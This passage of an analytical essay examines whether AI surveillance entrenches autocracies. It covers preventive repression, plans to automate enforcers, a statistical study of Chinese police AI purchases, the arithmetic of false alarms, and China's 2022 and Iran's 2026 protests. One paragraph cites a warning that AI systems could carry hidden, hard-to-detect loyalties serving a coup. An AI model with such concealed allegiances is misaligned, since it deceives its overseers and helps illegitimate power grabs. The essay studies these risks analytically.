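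The same reasoning affects how to interpret the law of coercive responsiveness. This is an inference, because Dragu and Lupu cite Davenport's work on responsive repression but do not discuss the law. Suppose a country has 100 protests in a year, and the police break up 40 of them. The government then uses AI surveillance to prevent 80 protests through early arrests and threats, and the police break up 8 of the remaining 20. A dataset of protests and police responses would omit the arrests and threats that had replaced the crackdowns. It would show only that protests and crackdowns had both fallen by 80 per cent, as the law would predict for a country that had become calmer.

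The police in this example still break up 40 per cent of protests. That proportion might change in practice if, as Ritter and Conrad argue, only the most determined groups protest despite prevention.

Russia offers some evidence of a move from response to prevention. Gould's *The other AI* (2023) describes a Reuters review of more than 2,000 Russian court cases that found the authorities had used facial recognition to help arrest hundreds of people. At first they used it to find people who had already joined demonstrations. After the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, they began to intercept people before they could protest. The technology made this possible, but the war also gave the government a stronger reason to prevent dissent, so it is unclear from these cases how much of the change was due to AI.

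Since prevented protests leave little trace, Dragu and Lupu suggest watching which technologies governments promote and which they block. In their model, a government that can block a technology allows it only if it expects to benefit. Those choices would be useful evidence of what rulers believe, but rulers can misjudge a technology.

### Could AI replace the people who enforce orders?

Even a government with excellent surveillance needs people to make arrests, guard prisons and run ministries, and those people can refuse. The strongest claim about entrenchment is that AI could remove this check. Entrenchment here means a lasting fall in the chance that a regime is removed or forced to change.

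Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, warn that leaders could make an AI workforce loyal only to themselves. They focus on how a small group could seize power, but the same workforce would help a ruler already in power. They also warn that AI systems could have secret loyalties that are hard to detect. Such loyalties would instead threaten a sitting autocrat, who could not be sure that automated police did not answer to someone else.

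Gunitsky (2026), in *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!*, summarises an article written with the security expert Bruce Schneier. Autocrats have usually chosen loyal subordinates over able ones, because the generals who win wars are also the best placed to stage a coup. Autocrats could use AI to avoid this choice, either by monitoring subordinates more closely or by replacing them.

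China has already monitored its bureaucracy with a system called Zero Trust, which compared more than 150 government databases and flagged 8,700 officials for embezzlement and nepotism. Officials disliked it so much that local governments began to withdraw it in 2019. Nagawa (2026), in *Will AI Surveillance End Bureaucratic Autonomy?*, expects autocrats to use such tools against officials who delay orders, leak documents or refuse to cooperate. Zero Trust suggests that such monitoring is technically possible, but that officials may have enough power to stop it.

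The evidence that governments are replacing staff with AI is mostly announcements. Gunitsky reports that Russia's digital development minister said in 2025 that AI could replace half of the country's officials. In 2026 the prime minister of the United Arab Emirates said that AI agents would take over half of federal government operations within two years. Neither statement shows that a government has done this, and office work is easier to automate than making arrests.

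Gunitsky and Schneier reply that automation would leave rulers dependent on a smaller group of people whom they understand even less. Engineers decide what a surveillance system flags and how it presents the results, and they could delay a warning without the ruler noticing. Russia's government seems aware of how much it needs such people. When IT specialists began to leave in 2022, it offered them subsidised mortgages and deferments from conscription. The reply depends on AI systems continuing to need people to maintain them. Gunitsky expects they will for the foreseeable future, but mentions a prominent AI researcher who thinks the systems will soon run themselves.

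Most autocracies would also have to rent advanced AI from abroad. In June 2026 an American export-control order barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two most advanced models, and the company shut them off for everyone until the end of the month. A regime that relied on such a model to run its police could lose access to it overnight. China is less exposed because its own companies build advanced models, but the state still depends on those private firms.

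Other critics doubt that better surveillance solves the problem of enforcement. *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem* (Lian, 2026) argues that "seeing is not enforcing", because a regime's enforcers can still shirk, defect or disobey. Iran's government installed AI-driven street cameras to detect women who broke the dress code, but women continued to defy it. Millions of people then joined the protests of January 2026. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) attributes the regime's survival to extreme violence, including the use of live ammunition and foreign Shia militias, and says the death toll may have exceeded 30,000.

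Iran is strong evidence against the idea that surveillance makes violence unnecessary. It is weaker evidence on whether AI could replace enforcers, because cameras can identify protesters but cannot detain or shoot them. The use of foreign militias suggests that loyalty still matters to rulers in a crisis, and that Iran's rulers were still seeking it from people in 2026.

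## Does AI surveillance reduce unrest in practice?

Police purchases of facial recognition appear to have modestly reduced local unrest in China. This estimate comes from *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023), which examines whether unrest leads police to buy AI and whether that AI then limits further unrest. But the purchases did not prevent China's nationwide protests of 2022, and Iran's surveillance cameras did not prevent a nationwide uprising in 2026.

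### What Chinese police bought after unrest

Beraja and colleagues took 9,267 unrest events in China between 2014 and 2020 from GDELT, a database that software compiles from news reports. The events include protests, public demands and threats, such as a threat to boycott. They also searched nearly 3 million government procurement contracts from 2013 to 2019 for purchases from 7,837 facial recognition companies. They compared each prefecture, an administrative area below the province, with itself over time and adjusted for changes that affected the whole country.

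When unrest rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how widely figures vary), police purchases of facial recognition rose by about 0.20 standard deviations in the next quarter. Very roughly, 18 more events in a prefecture led to 0.7 more contracts. Purchases were only slightly higher just before the unrest, so police seem to have been reacting to it. Using weather as an instrument for unrest gives a larger estimate, of 0.35 to 0.38. But that method divides the data at random, and the median estimate across 100 random divisions was 0.24, close to the 0.20 found without the instrument.

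Police also bought more high-resolution cameras after unrest. A year after buying AI, police departments hired fewer officers, and a larger share of their recruits worked at desks instead of on patrol. These hiring changes support Feldstein's argument that AI saves labour, but they do not show that total spending on policing fell.

The finding resembles the law of coercive responsiveness, except that police respond to protest by buying surveillance equipment rather than with arrests or violence. This comparison is an inference, because Beraja and colleagues do not cite Davenport. The purchases are also both responsive and preventive repression, since police buy the equipment in response to one protest in order to stop the next.

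### Whether the purchases worked

Beraja and colleagues tested whether weather that makes unrest more likely had less effect where police had already bought more AI. They could not simply compare unrest in prefectures with more and less AI, because unrest itself causes police to buy AI. The table shows how much the effect of such weather falls when accumulated purchases are one standard deviation higher. The ranges are approximate and calculated from the published standard errors.

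| Accumulated purchases | Fall in the weather's effect | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Police AI | 25% | 0% to 49% |
| Police AI combined with cameras | 62% | 13% to 111% |
| AI bought by other public bodies | 5% | -2% to 11% |

Cameras alone had no such effect. This makes sense if police cannot watch all their footage and need software to find people in it.

The basic result for police AI is significant only at the 10 per cent level, which is weak by the usual standards of social science. It is significant at the 5 per cent level after controlling for population, or for population, income and government revenue together. Controlling for police hiring barely changes the result.

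Another possible explanation is that well-run prefectures both buy more technology and have less unrest. If so, any kind of AI should be associated with less unrest, including AI bought by bodies such as hospitals and schools. The estimate for non-police AI is much smaller than the one for police AI, as Beraja and colleagues expected, but the ranges for the two estimates overlap, so chance could account for some of the difference.

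The 25 per cent is a share of the weather's effect on unrest, not of all unrest. In average weather, one standard deviation more AI was associated with 0.008 standard deviations less unrest, which is almost nothing. AI seems to have limited surges in unrest more than it lowered the usual level. This is uncertain because prefectures with more unrest buy more AI, which could hide a larger reduction in ordinary times.

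### Limits of the Chinese evidence

The unrest data come from news reports, and China controls its media. Beraja and colleagues reply that Chinese censors have generally not targeted reports of local unrest, and that counts from other sources, such as Radio Free Asia, are very similar. They also find the same pattern for protests, demands and threats, which censors probably treat differently. But if prefectures that bought AI also became better at keeping unrest out of the news, the study would overstate how much the AI reduced unrest.

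Weather has the same weakness here as in Ritter and Conrad's study, because it can affect outcomes through routes other than protest. Beraja and colleagues account for two of these routes, local income and government revenue, but cannot rule out others. Weather alone did not strongly predict unrest in their data, so they combined local weather with whether unrest was occurring elsewhere in China on the same day.

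The study also covers an earlier generation of AI. Current models can read messages and summarise files as well as match faces, so their effect on unrest could be larger, unless protesters gain as much from them.

Beraja and colleagues claim that AI supplies part of the Chinese state's coercive capacity, and that repression in turn helps the AI industry. They deny that China's political stability rests mainly on AI. Two years after winning a first police contract that followed unrest, a company had produced about ten more software products than it otherwise would have, an increase of 49 per cent. About half of these were for commercial customers. Such companies were also 3 to 4 percentage points more likely to start exporting than companies whose first contract came from a non-police body in an area with similar unrest.

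Beraja and colleagues describe a possible cycle in which spending on repression funds innovation, which then makes repression more effective. The evidence for the second step is weaker because it depends on the estimate significant only at the 10 per cent level.

Simple counts of protests seem to contradict the study. *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence* (Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues, 2026) cites the China Dissent Monitor, which recorded a continuing rise in public dissent as digital control grew. Both findings could be true if grievances such as unpaid wages and land seizures grew faster than surveillance could suppress the resulting protests. Carrozza and colleagues accept that surveillance may be preventing some dissent, but argue that the results fall well short of the technology's promise.

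### The calibration dilemma

Facial recognition identifies people, but some governments also hope to predict who will become a threat. Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that any predictive system creates a calibration dilemma, because someone has to decide how suspicious a person must look before the system flags them. If the threshold is low, police waste time on innocent people and cause resentment, but if it is high, they miss real opponents.

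Real threats are rare, which makes the problem worse. Suppose a system scans a million people, ten of whom are real threats, and classifies 99 per cent of threats and 99 per cent of innocent people correctly. It will catch about ten threats but also flag 1 per cent of the 999,990 innocent people, or about 10,000. Only about one in a thousand of the people it flags will be a threat. The table repeats the calculation for more accurate systems.

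| Accuracy | Threats flagged | Innocent people flagged | Share of those flagged who are threats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 10 | 10,000 | 0.1% |
| 99.9% | 10 | 1,000 | 1% |
| 99.99% | 10 | 100 | 9% |
| 99.999% | 10 | 10 | 50% |

Anastasopoulos and Lian conclude that "no amount of processing power can change this arithmetic". The table shows that this is too strong. More computing power would not change the formula, but if it made the system more accurate, police would have fewer people to investigate. At 99.999 per cent accuracy, they would have only twenty.

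Governments could also use a second system to check each alarm. If that system were 99 per cent accurate and made independent errors, it would reduce 10,000 false alarms to about 100 and lose almost none of the real threats. Anastasopoulos and Lian expect human checks to cause a bottleneck, but an AI model that could read each person's records might do many of these checks. The gain would be smaller in practice, because two systems that use the same data tend to make the same mistakes.

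The argument therefore depends on whether prediction could ever become so accurate. A face match has a right answer, even if the software gets it wrong. Whether someone will join a protest next month may depend on a price rise that has not happened or a friend who has not yet called. Anastasopoulos and Lian give two further reasons for doubt:

- **People adapt.** Once they learn which words, routes or contacts attract attention, they use coded language or leave their phones at home. A model that learned from last year's behaviour then becomes less useful.
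- **Officials distort the data.** Local officials may hide incidents when their superiors want stability, and exaggerate threats when their superiors want vigilance.

Self-censorship can weaken the models too. In Truex's *Will AI Create Permanent Dictatorships?*, the political scientist Molly Roberts describes Eddie Yang's argument that a censorship model must be trained on examples of sensitive posts, and that frightened people write few of them. When people suddenly speak openly in a crisis, the model may fail to recognise what they write.

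These are good reasons to doubt that prediction will become nearly perfect, but a government may not need near-perfect prediction. People who avoid phones and public platforms are harder to track but also harder to recruit. Anastasopoulos and Lian themselves argue that much of AI's power comes from a "panopticon bluff", in which people obey because they believe the state sees everything. They expect the bluff to fail once people see the system make mistakes, but even a poor system could reduce dissent until then.

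How much a false alarm harms the government also depends on what the police do next. Detaining 10,000 innocent people would anger many families, while sending them a warning would do the government much less harm. Stimson Center's *Resisting Iran's High-Tech War on Women* reports that Iran's authorities became reluctant to arrest large numbers of women who broke the dress code, because they feared another uprising. They relied more on text-message warnings, usually with fines. So many women were breaking the rule that the main difficulty was enforcing it. False alarms are a bigger problem when dissent is rare and therefore hard to predict.

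### Known faces and unknown opponents

Anastasopoulos and Lian accept that AI works much better when the police already have a suspect. The state can find one known activist in a station without guessing the intentions of everyone else there. Loucaides's *The changing face of protest* describes how Moscow police compared a woman named Zhivtsova with a photograph on a smartphone and held her for a few hours on the day of an anti-war demonstration. The police had identified her correctly but misjudged her intentions, as she had not planned to attend.

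Identifying people after a protest also avoids much of the calibration dilemma, because everyone in the footage was at least present. The police only have to work out who they were. They can still make mistakes, since searching a database of 100 million faces with a false match rate of one in a million would produce about 100 wrong candidates for each person. Police can narrow these down with other evidence, such as phone locations.

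This distinction may explain how surveillance can help a government arrest protesters without helping it predict a protest. Events in China and Iran fit this pattern, although AI's role in each country is hard to isolate.

### China's White Paper protests

During the Covid-19 pandemic, China gave people health codes, usually green, yellow or red, that determined whether they could travel or enter public places. Anastasopoulos and Lian regard these codes as an example of the calibration dilemma. Some people received red codes and had to quarantine without a clear explanation or a workable way to appeal. In 2022, local officials in Henan province reportedly turned codes red to stop bank customers from travelling to a protest over their frozen deposits.

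The Henan case is weaker evidence for the dilemma than the mistaken quarantines are, because the officials apparently knew whom they wanted to stop and were not relying on a bad prediction. It does show how easily a government can use a public health system for political ends, and how much anger this can cause when people find out.

In November 2022, protests against Covid restrictions spread to several Chinese cities. Demonstrators in what became known as the White Paper movement held up blank sheets of paper, which expressed dissent without containing any words to ban. Carrozza and colleagues note that the movement had grown over months despite extensive censorship and surveillance, and that some protesters criticised the central leadership directly.

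On 7 December the government announced the broadest easing of restrictions since the pandemic began. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this cycle of tightening and sudden loosening "threshold whiplash". The protests were one reason for the change, but the economy and local administrations were also under strain. The authorities also detained or pressured some protesters and suppressed discussion of the protests. The government gave way on Covid policy but kept its hold on power, and identifying protesters afterwards may have helped it do so.

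### Iran's uprising of 2026

Iran's protests began on 28 December 2025 over the economy and soon became demands for political change. Sara Hossain, chair of the UN fact-finding mission, told the Human Rights Council that security forces used lethal force against protesters and bystanders who posed no imminent threat of death or serious injury, and that 8 and 9 January were the deadliest days (UN Geneva, *HRC 63- Human Rights in Iran*, 2026). The mission had no access to the country and relied on 73 witness interviews, satellite images, video and documents. It concluded that the crackdown amounted to crimes against humanity (The National, *Iran protest crackdown amounted to crimes against humanity, UN mission says*, 2026).

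The death toll is still disputed. The government said in January that 3,117 people had been killed, and it has published a list of 3,038 names. In February, *US-based rights group says Iran death toll tops 7,000* gave a count by Human Rights Activists in Iran of 7,002 deaths, including 214 security personnel, with another 11,730 cases under review. AP's *Deaths from Iran's crackdown on protests has surpassed 7,000, activists say* (2026) notes that the group's counts were accurate in earlier unrest, but AP could not verify this one.

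Salari (2026), in *Iran protests death toll could surpass 30,000, reports claim*, gives death toll estimates ranging from 3,100 to over 30,000 and says that conditions in Iran hampered verification. The highest figures are early estimates, not counts of identified victims. Hossain told the council that the real toll may be "significantly higher" than the government's list but did not endorse a particular number. Even by the government's own figure, the killing was on a very large scale, so the conclusion that Iran relied on mass violence does not depend on the highest estimate.

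Arrests and executions continued for months. The official total in September was 6,000 arrests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Iran police chief says 6,000 people arrested so far over January protests* (2026), but Human Rights Activists in Iran had counted 52,941 detentions by February. The UN mission found that between March and the end of August, Iran executed at least 29 men in connection with the protests.

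Reuters' *Iran's wartime hunt for protesters at home and abroad* (2026) reports that many Iranians say fear now keeps people off the streets. The United States and Israel had begun attacking Iran on 28 February, and Hossain said the government used the war as a pretext for more repression. The later quiet could reflect the killings, the executions, the war or surveillance, and their effects cannot be separated.

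### Facial recognition and the later arrests

*Eyes of Iran* (Abdelilah and Métézeau, 2026) used leaked contracts to trace Iran's secret purchase of FindFace from 2019 onwards. This Russian facial recognition program could help to find protesters. One contract covered software that could search recorded video for 100 million faces in under three seconds. Another, from 2021, provided for live identification from 200 cameras. With recorded footage, police can wait until a protest ends and arrest people later at home.

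Iran owns the software, but that does not prove it used it in January 2026. Abdelilah and Métézeau interviewed Nima Fatemi, a cybersecurity researcher who assumes that it was in use, but they say that nobody can verify this on the ground. In *Street Surveillance and Identity Discovery in the Islamic Republic* (December 2025), Holistic Resilience judged that full facial recognition was still technically out of Iran's reach. Both accounts could be partly right if Iran had working software in some places but not a national system.

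My Privacy Blog's *The Digital Iron Curtain* describes interrogators showing detainees facial recognition matches, phone location data and screenshots of their social media posts. This is weak evidence because the blog is relaying other reporting. Even if the account is accurate, the phone data and screenshots might have been enough to identify the same people. AI may well have helped with the arrests, but the evidence does not show how many people Iran would have failed to find without it.

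### What the two uprisings can show

China and Iran both had mass protests despite extensive surveillance, which is evidence against the idea that surveillance can make an uprising impossible. Surveillance may still have prevented other protests, which would not appear in this comparison. The two cases are therefore compatible with the modest reduction in unrest that Beraja and colleagues found in Chinese prefectures.

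The governments also responded differently. China changed its policy and made arrests, while Iran carried out mass killings. Chinese protesters mainly wanted an end to Covid restrictions, which the government could grant without giving up power, while many Iranians wanted a change of regime. The protesters' demands may have influenced each government's response more than the quality of its surveillance did.

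Carrozza and colleagues think AI may matter more in countries that are becoming autocratic than in those that already are. China built its system over decades on top of neighbourhood committees, local officials and police stations. A government without such a network can now buy cameras and software as a package. In China, however, AI had a larger effect when combined with cameras, and police departments also recruited more desk staff as they adopted it. So a government that buys the software but lacks trained officers to act on its results may benefit much less.
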